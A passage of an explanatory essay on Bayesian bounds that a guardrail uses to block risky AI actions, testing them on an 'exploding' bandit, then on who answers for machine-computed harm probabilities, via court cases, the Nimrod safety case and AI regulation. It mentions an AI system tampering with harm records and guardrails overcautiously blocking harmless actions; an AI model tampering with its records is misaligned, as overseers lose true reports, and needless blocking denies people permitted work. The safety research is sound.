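| 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Bengio and colleagues prove the following about the bound. Choose a small number δ. If

α < δ × the prior of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds the bound, at any time or in any situation.

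The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Suppose the true theory, C, has a prior of 0.01. The reciprocal starts at 100 and, because C generates the data, never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, you could buy at 100, sell at 2,000 and expect to make a profit. The chance is therefore at most 5%, so C's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.0005. As long as the posterior stays above α, the program keeps C, and the bound is at least as high as C's harm probability.

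If δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005 to protect against theory C with Developer One's prior. Both developers' bounds are then 1 in 100, and the regulator should refuse both systems. With α = 0.01, where Developer One's system just passes, the theorem gives no protection against C, because δ would have to be greater than 1.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows which prior to put into the condition. The operator has to decide how small the true theory's prior might be. If there were a million theories with equal priors, δ = 0.05 would require α to be below 1 in 20 million. The program might then keep a great many theories, and a single alarming one would be enough to block an action.

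### A probability under the true theory

The "probability at least 1 − δ" in the theorem is a probability under the true theory, not anyone's credence. Like the confidence level of a classical confidence interval, it describes how often the bound would be high enough if that theory generated the data repeatedly.

The two kinds of probability can differ greatly. Developer One's credence in theory C after the trial is about 0.1%, so with α = 0.01 Developer One is 99.9% confident that the bound of 1 in 10,000 is high enough. The theorem offers no guarantee in this case. The reasoning about share prices also implies that if C were true, the chance of its posterior ever falling as far as it did in the trial would be at most about 11%. That figure isn't a credence in C either, because it assumes C is true.

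The statisticians Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) use the same mathematics in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. They put "prior" and "posterior" in quotation marks and call the prior a "working" one, because nobody has to believe it. In one example, someone draws balls from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls without putting them back. After 61 draws, their method shows with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green. The guarantee holds for any working prior that is chosen before the draws and gives every possibility some weight. A bad prior only makes the range of remaining possibilities wider. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) extends the idea to estimating unknown functions, and finds that the range widens gradually as the prior gets worse.

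This is the best case for a bound without an owner. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas keep a theory as long as its prior divided by its posterior is below a fixed number, which is 20 for 95% confidence. This compares each theory's posterior with its own prior, so nobody needs to guess the prior of the true theory. For theory C, the ratio after the trial is 9.5 with Developer One's prior and 7.6 with Developer Two's. Both are below 20, so both programs keep C and give a bound of 1 in 100. After a second similar batch, the ratios are about 92 and 68, so both programs drop C and give a bound of 1 in 10,000. The developers get the same bound each time without agreeing on a prior.

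The method doesn't help when the data can't distinguish a dangerous theory from a safe one. If theory D, the one about hospitals in a heatwave, is on the list with any prior above zero, its ratio stays as low as theory A's until a heatwave comes, and the bound stays at 1 in 100. The regulator would have to refuse the system however well the trial went. The rule with the cut-off α can drop D if its prior is low enough, and then approve the system. But that approval depends on somebody's judgement that D is improbable, and the bound was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

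Keeping theories that the data can't separate does have one advantage. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories about harm, one about when it occurs and the other about when someone records it. If α is small enough, the program very probably keeps both until the recording system fails. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the AI system can avoid tampering even the first time.

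### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a "bandit", a standard problem, named after slot machines, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the reward. There were ten actions, each with ten features that could be on or off. The program could see the features but had to infer a hidden list of ten matching preferences, also on or off. An action's average reward was the number of its features that were on and whose matching preference was also on, and each reward included random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible preference lists was a theory, and all had the same prior.

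If a reward went above a certain level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The most profitable actions were therefore also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues intended this to model a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

They compared four filters that blocked an action if the estimated probability of an explosion was above a threshold. One filter used the true theory, which a real filter would not have access to. Another used the ordinary average over the theories. The other two used the bound from the largest product and the bound with the cut-off α.

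With a low threshold, the cheating filter and the averaging filter had almost no explosions. With a threshold of 10%, even the cheating filter had many, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The averaging filter also had frequent explosions at higher thresholds and generally got less reward than the cheating one. The performance of the filter with the cut-off depended heavily on α. It rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, so the machine often exploded, and it blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did sometimes better and sometimes worse than the averaging filter, but the two were similar. The filter based on the largest product was about as cautious as the one with a low α.

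The bound didn't clearly beat the average, even in a problem that suited it. The true theory was always on the list, and the program could calculate the posterior exactly for all 1,024 theories. To apply the theorem with δ = 0.05, Bengio and colleagues would have needed an α below about 1 in 20,000.

In a separate test, they measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when they looked only at actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low. Its good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, so an operator who checked only how often a bound held could be badly misled about the actions that matter most.

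Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A human mentor might remedy this by showing the system what it can safely do. They also expect the set of plausible theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

### Stating only part of a prior

Safety engineers including Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have developed conservative Bayesian inference, another way to avoid relying on a full prior. An assessor states only the few beliefs she can justify. Many complete priors are consistent with those beliefs, and together they form a credal set. The engineers then calculate which of these priors leads to the worst conclusion once the data are taken into account.

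Bishop and colleagues add test results to the worst-case bound *x* + *y* − *xy*, in which *x* is an assessor's doubt that the probability of failure is at most *y*. That bound allows for certain failure if she is wrong, but a single success rules this out. After *n* successes in a row, the worst prior puts the doubt *x* on some lower probability of failure *z*, and the bound becomes

[(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)ⁿ*y* + *x*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*z*] ÷ [(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)ⁿ + *x*(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

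with *z* chosen to make the result as large as possible. A very high *z* would make the run of successes almost impossible, and a very low one would hardly matter. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 2,000. The bound is about 1 in 95 before any tests, but about 1 in 1,700 after only 50 successes.

The result for the grid is similar. If the official is 99% confident that the yearly probability of a fatal blackout is at most 1.6 in 100,000, her worst case starts at about 1 in 100. After 44 system-years without a fatal blackout, it falls to just under the limit of 1 in 10,000. Establishing that limit from the record alone would take tens of thousands of system-years. The result depends mostly on her 99% confidence. If she were only 90% confident, she would need about 470 system-years. The calculation also assumes that the years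 are independent and typical of those to come, so 44 system-years with cool summers wouldn't be enough.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. They calculate how many miles a car must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles. One who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million. A RAND Corporation study that used classical statistics and no prior arrived at 275 million. A conservative method can require less evidence than a standard one if the assessor starts with enough confidence.

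The worst prior is hard to read as anybody's belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, write that such priors "do not represent the assessor's beliefs per se", which lie in the few statements she made. The worst prior also changes with the data and with the claim under test, so the results could not all be the beliefs of a single imaginary sceptic. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the prior that gives the least confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and an engineer who uses one for the other's purpose will be too optimistic.

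In a later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain why the worst prior still matters. An assessor needn't hold it, but she could have held it before seeing the data without contradicting anything she had said, and her doubts would then have been justified. She can therefore use the bound to answer an objector who accepts her stated beliefs and disputes everything else.

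Keeping only a few facts about a prior can greatly increase the number of tests required. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider how many successes in a row would justify a probability of about 99% that software will handle its next 46 tasks. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities alike, the answer is 4,602. When they keep only the weight this prior gives to failure probabilities below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the answer rises to 46,861. An assessor who uses the full uniform prior needs over 42,000 fewer tests because she relies on details of it that she may never have thought about.

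### The beliefs that remain

Conservative Bayesian inference still requires an assessor to believe something, though only a few statements. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car's new surroundings are no more dangerous than the old ones. As the number of successful tests in the old surroundings increases from none to 1,000, her confidence in the car rises from 84.4% to about 89.9% and then levels off. Her stated beliefs and the reliability she is trying to establish determine this limit, which more tests in the old surroundings can't raise.

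Some of these beliefs are easy to overlook. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, much as LawZero's guardrail would allow or block an action. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose an assessor assumes only that its total failure rate can't be zero, and the monitor then raises one false alarm. A sceptic can reply that a good monitor's rare failures would all be missed dangers, so the false alarm proves that this monitor isn't good. The assessor's worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. To answer the sceptic, she must also assume that even a good monitor has some minimum rate, above zero, of each kind of failure. If the log recorded only "a failure", the sceptic couldn't make this argument, so having less information would leave the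 assessor more confident.

The cut-off α is partly a matter of policy, like the limit of 1 in 10,000. A lower α blocks more harmless actions and lets through fewer harmful ones, and a regulator can endorse a particular balance without believing anything about blackouts. But anyone who relies on the theorem's guarantee with α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 assumes that the true theory has a prior above 2%. Developer One gives theory C only 1%, so the guarantee wouldn't hold if C were true. The regulator would need a reason to think the true theory isn't one with a low prior.

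All the bounds on theories also assume that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen if it isn't. Suppose a program considers only two theories of a coin, that it lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time, but the coin is fair. As the tosses continue, the program will keep switching forever between being almost certain of one theory and almost certain of the other. If heads counted as harm, the program would repeatedly drop the 90% theory and give a bound of 10%, when the true probability was 50%. Lowering α would make this happen less often but wouldn't prevent it.

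In the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee relative to the Bayesian posterior instead of the true theory. This removes the theorem's dependence on the prior of the true theory, but it also means that the theorem doesn't limit the true probability of harm. They leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers. An official who used either theorem to license the grid system would still have to judge for herself whether anyone had thought of theory D.

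## Who answers for the number when it proves wrong?

Suppose the official decides that people have searched hard enough for missing theories and licenses the grid system at 1.6 in 100,000. In its first year, a blackout kills a hospital patient. People will say the number was wrong and ask who answers for it.

The death alone doesn't prove the number wrong. Developer One can treat it as more data, multiplying each theory's posterior by its yearly probability of harm and dividing by the sum of the products. Theory A then has a probability of about 6%, B of 29% and C of 65%. So Developer One should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that the true risk is no higher than the limit and the grid was unlucky. A regulator that licensed 500 such systems for 20 years, each exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, should expect one fatal blackout even if every number it certified was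 correct.

An inquiry therefore has to examine how people arrived at the number and what they did with it. Developer One's modellers chose the inputs, so the inquiry can ask them why theory C started at 1%. The engineers who ran the computation answer for whether the output follows from those inputs. It wouldn't if they had loaded last year's sensor file or drawn too few samples. The regulator certified the result and has to defend that decision. The operator relied on the result when it switched the system on. If it had connected twice as many substations as the trial covered, it would be at fault even if the number was right for the trial.

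The inquiry could ask all of this without finding out whether anybody had a credence of 1.6 in 100,000.

### Accepting without believing

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained how people can commit themselves to something they don't believe. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when you decide what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. He argued that a jury's verdict should state what the jurors accept. A juror who has read about the defendant's earlier convictions in a newspaper may be unable to stop believing that he is guilty, but she can exclude what she read from her reasoning.

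Wray used a similar distinction to deny that a board believes a number just because it has adopted it. The board can still be asked to justify the number. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary, so asking people to justify what they accept is at least as reasonable as asking them to justify what they believe. In Cohen's view, people who accept some premises are also committed to whatever they can see follows from them. A regulator that accepts Developer One's model for licensing must therefore accept that the risk over forty years is about 6 in 10,000. It can't give a minister a lower figure just because 6 in 10,000 sounds alarming. Since acceptance depends on context, the regulator may use a more pessimistic number when it plans for emergencies, but it should be able to explain the difference.

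Belief matters in the law of fraud. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), an investor sued the directors of a tramway company whose prospectus had wrongly claimed a right to use steam power. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it or doesn't care whether it is true. The directors had honestly believed the claim, so they weren't liable for fraud. An official who announces that "the yearly risk is 1.6 in 100,000" without believing it has a weaker defence than they did. She would do better to certify that the regulator accepts the figure for licensing, and to explain why it does.

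Negligence depends instead on whether people took the care that a reasonable person in their position would have taken. An official could be negligent without ever having formed a view about theory C. She could also think the risk was higher and not be negligent, if she had followed a sound procedure and reported her doubts.

Someone can be accountable for a number without believing it, although belief can make people more careful. An engineer who expects a fatal blackout only once in 62,500 years will be startled by three near misses in a month and want to know why they happened. An official who accepted the number because the rules required it may file the reports and do nothing more. If people accept a number without believing it, someone needs an explicit duty to look for signs that it is wrong.

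### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We ordinarily hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either, and that society would therefore have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

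The argument seems to fit a guardrail that weighs millions of machine-written theories. Suppose it gives too little weight to one of those theories and so lets the grid system disconnect a line that supplies a clinic. No person chose the weight or read the theory, and nobody knew the guardrail was evaluating the action. People built it because they couldn't work out such probabilities themselves.

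People who can't predict a particular error can still know that there will be errors. Even a well-calibrated guardrail will probably let some harms through if it approves millions of actions, and its operators know this before they switch it on. Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander can have enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it without controlling each thing an autonomous weapon does. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because it depends on the arrangements people make while they develop a technology. A company can choose not to release a learning machine that it doesn't understand.

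These replies seem right about the decision to deploy the guardrail, but they don't explain why this particular number was wrong. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish the problem of deciding who deserves blame from the problem of finding someone who can explain to the people affected what happened.

Compensation is easier, because the law can require it without finding anyone at fault. The European Union's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The patient's family could therefore receive money even though nobody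 could say why the guardrail gave the theory so little weight. They would probably also want an explanation, which the directive can't provide when no person or record has one.

### A DNA program in a murder trial

Courts have already had to decide whose statement it is when a program computes a probability. One case concerned a man strangled in New York State in 2010. The state police laboratory tested DNA from the victim's shirt collar, but its analysts disregarded any signal below a fixed threshold. That left them with 4 of the 15 genetic markers, and they calculated a 1 in 1,088 chance that an unrelated person's DNA would fit the sample. A commercial program called TrueAllele, which applies Bayes' theorem and also uses the weaker signals, gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the same sample.

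The defendant, John Wakefield, asked for TrueAllele's source code. He argued that the code was the "declarant", the legal term for whoever makes a statement, and that he had a constitutional right to confront it. New York's highest court disagreed. DiFiore wrote in *People v Wakefield* (2022) that the program's report was "testimonial" because the company behind TrueAllele had prepared it for the prosecution. Wakefield was therefore entitled to confront a witness about the report, but the source code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined". An analyst had set the program's parameters after examining the data. The laboratory analyst who processed the samples testified, as did Mark Perlin, who founded the company and developed the software.

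The court thus attributed the number to people who could answer questions about it. The laboratory analyst could answer for the samples, and Perlin could answer for the assumptions and the method. The court didn't ask how confident Perlin himself was that the DNA was Wakefield's.

Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but thought the trial court had been wrong to admit the program's results. The program's 170,000 lines of code were a trade secret, and Perlin had taken part in all the validation studies that the prosecution put in evidence. The majority relied on the whole body of validation studies, several of which outside laboratories had done independently, and noted that Wakefield hadn't used the proper motion to show why he needed the code. Rivera's objection still seems important for harm probabilities, because a witness can't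 usefully answer for a choice that the questioner has no way of discovering.

### The proposed federal rule

Wakefield at least had an expert to question. American federal courts have been considering what to do when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. A draft rule went out for public comment in August 2025, and UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces it. Under the draft, a machine's output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a human witness would have to meet it to give the same opinion. The draft exempted "basic scientific instruments". The comment period was still open when the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) reviewed the proposal that November.

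The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to advance its proposed rule on machine-generated evidence. Most commentators had found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether such evidence should ever be admissible without a supporting expert. The committee's new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft, if nobody can explain the process, a court should usually find it unreliable unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low.

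The committee didn't put the new draft out for comment, and planned to discuss it with technical and legal experts in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to chatbot output and use the rule's existing exceptions to decide when to admit it. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, but according to the abstract in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the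 speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

If the patient's family sued in federal court and the operator wanted to use the 1.6 in 100,000 figure to show that it had been careful, the new draft would normally require it to produce an expert. The expert would have to defend the method's reliability but wouldn't have to hold that credence.

### The Nimrod safety case

Having several organisations answer for a judgement doesn't guarantee that any of them has checked it. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he called the deeper causes "organizational and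 managerial".

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to the review, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed the danger of a fire around the hot pipe as Hazard H73. An extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* states that the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that H73 was in both groups, which means the company hadn't finished assessing it. The leader of the ministry's project team, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable".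 He admitted that it should have had a higher grade, according to a news report reposted in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on a pilots' forum.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the 2009 review, which called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review blamed all three organisations. BAE Systems had rushed the work and given the others the misleading impression that it was complete and ready for them to sign off. The ministry's team had accepted it with little challenge, and QinetiQ had signed it off without properly reading the reports. The review also criticised ten individuals by name. It based its criticism on what people had done and failed to do, so it didn't need to establish how likely any of them had privately thought a fire was.

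More signatures add protection only if the signatories check the work separately. Suppose each of three organisations reads the file independently and has a 50% chance of noticing an unresolved hazard. All three will miss it one time in eight. If two of them sign only because the third has signed, the certificate still carries three signatures, but the hazard will be missed half the time.

### Roy Meadow and a figure from other people's work

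Roy Meadow told a court that the chance of two cot deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. He had taken the figure from a study by others and apparently believed it. Litigation Letter's *Immunity for honest expert* reports that a disciplinary panel of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, still found him guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered his name erased from the medical register.

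Meadow appealed, and in February 2006 Mr Justice Collins overturned the finding. Collins held that honest expert witnesses needed protection from disciplinary proceedings over their evidence, partly because fear of such proceedings might discourage experts from testifying. The Council appealed, and the Court of Appeal gave its decision that October (Judicial Communications Office, *Media summary of Judgment*, 2006). The judges reversed Collins on immunity, so regulators can discipline experts for what they say in court. But by two to one, they agreed with him that Meadow's conduct didn't amount to serious professional misconduct. In 2011, the Supreme Court also removed British experts' immunity from negligence claims by their own clients.

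The case separates the duty to answer for a number from the blame that follows. Meadow had to answer for the figure although he hadn't produced it, and his honesty affected only how serious the fault was. This partly addresses Rougier and Crucifix's complaint that people who quote someone else's probability have nothing at stake. A professional body can give them a stake by holding them responsible for choosing to quote it. Rougier and Crucifix also doubt that a decision maker can avoid blame by choosing a respected source, and recall the old marketing line that "nobody ever got fired for buying IBM equipment". An official who relies on Developer One's number would likewise have to explain why she thought Developer One was good enough.

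### Records that trace an error to a choice

In 2005, a British newspaper reported that the chances of the Gulf Stream shutting down "are now thought to be greater than 50%". Goldstein, who quotes the line, was reasonably confident that no climate scientist had done an analysis that could support it. The sentence didn't name anyone a reader could ask. An inquiry into a machine-computed probability of harm would also have no one to question unless somebody had recorded who made each choice behind the number.

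| Choice | What the named person answers for | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Set of theories | How thoroughly people or software searched for dangers | Theories considered, theories rejected and the reasons |
| Prior | The starting weights, or the rule that produced them | Alternatives tried, and the result with each |
| Likelihood and data | The sensor assumptions and the selection of trials | Original data and everything left out |
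| Definition of harm | Which injuries count, and compared with what | Borderline cases and how the definition treats them |
| Computation | Whether the output follows from the inputs | The exact software version, settings and random seeds |
| Decision to rely | Whether the number was good enough for this use | Known doubts, conditions of use and any dissent |

It is easy to overlook which version of the software produced a number. Perlin testified in the Wakefield case that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions since 1999 and that the team had "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones, so someone who doubted an old result might be unable to reproduce it. Under the notes to the redrafted evidence rule, courts would ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

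With complete records, investigators could repeat the calculation and change one choice at a time. If they replaced Developer One's prior with Developer Two's, the system would fail, so the choice of prior decided the outcome. If they doubled the harm probability under every theory to allow for a broader definition of harm, the result would be only 3.3 in 100,000 and the system would still pass, so any mistake by the person who signed for the definition was not the reason the system got its licence.

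Sometimes correcting a single error would not change the outcome. If the investigators conclude that theory C should have had a prior of 5% and a relative likelihood of 0.2, correcting only the prior gives 6.1 in 100,000 and correcting only the likelihood gives 2.7 in 100,000. The system passes in both cases, but it fails when both are corrected, which gives 1.1 in 10,000. The modeller who chose the prior and the engineer who assessed the sensors could each truthfully say that the system would still have passed if only their own error had been corrected. This is a good reason to have someone answer for the whole calculation as well, much as the rules for earthquake studies make a project leader responsible for the validity of the result.

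Nobody can answer for a theory that nobody thought of, so the person responsible for the set of theories can answer only for how the team searched for them. If the missing theory, D, turns out to be true, investigators should ask whether a competent team would have considered heatwaves. If an engineer had raised heatwaves in a meeting and a manager had dismissed the concern, a record of that meeting would matter more than anything in the posterior.

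### What AI laws and developers require

Current rules identify who is responsible for an AI system, but rarely who is responsible for each assumption behind a probability. The European Union's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, which would include the grid system. Under the rules for such systems, which the EU is phasing in, the supplier must sign a declaration that the system complies. The declaration gives the signatory's name and position and states that the supplier alone is responsible for issuing it. The technical file must describe the main design choices and assumptions, and the people responsible must date and sign the test reports. These requirements are fairly close to the table above, except that nobody has to sign separately for a prior or a set of theories. For electricity systems, the supplier generally assesses compliance itself,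 without outside approval.

A voluntary European code from 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models commits its signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking the most serious risks. "Owning" a risk here means managing it, which a person can do without holding any particular degree of belief about it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require a named individual to sign the assessments. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published 1.6 in 100,000 would therefore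 have a defence if the number proved wrong, but only if it had both been honest and had reasonable grounds for the number.

Developers' own frameworks mostly specify who decides. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy gave the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. Under OpenAI's framework of the same year, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, which the company's leaders could accept or reject. Both arrangements identify who relied on an assessment, but an outsider would need the underlying reports to learn who had estimated a particular probability, and from what.

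None of these laws and frameworks requires a Bayesian harm probability. If regulators start asking for one, they will have to decide which parts of the calculation someone must sign for.

### When a signature becomes a formality

One objection is that people will sign without thinking, as QinetiQ's staff did for the Nimrod. An official with forty applications on her desk may treat signing as a formality. Worse, a company may choose a junior employee to sign so that the blame falls on that employee instead of the people who made the decisions.

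Lawmakers have tried to prevent this with personal penalties for senior people. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the American Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports. Many of them then had their subordinates sign supporting certificates. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a judge in a civil case ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. If a penalty depends on proof of what a signatory knew, the signatory has a reason not to find out. A duty to make reasonable inquiries avoids this, because a signatory can breach it by failing to find out.

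Others have tried changing the form, but moving the signature line probably won't make the signer read the file. A widely publicised 2012 paper reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration before filling it in rather than after. Several of the same researchers later failed to reproduce the effect in larger experiments, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

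According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Nimrod Review made 90 recommendations. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes one that would replace safety cases with "Risk Cases". These would be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning that the people who work with a system would write the argument for its safety. The Ministry of Defence also set up a new aviation safety authority and made named "duty holders" personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. Duty holders have some power over that risk, because they can restrict flying if it is too high.

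That power matters because we learn little from a signature if the signatory could not have withheld it. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Allan McDonald, the booster manufacturer's senior representative at the site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A more senior manager signed in his place, and the shuttle took off the next morning. McDonald's refusal didn't save the crew, but he was able to tell the presidential commission who had objected, on what grounds, and who had overruled them.
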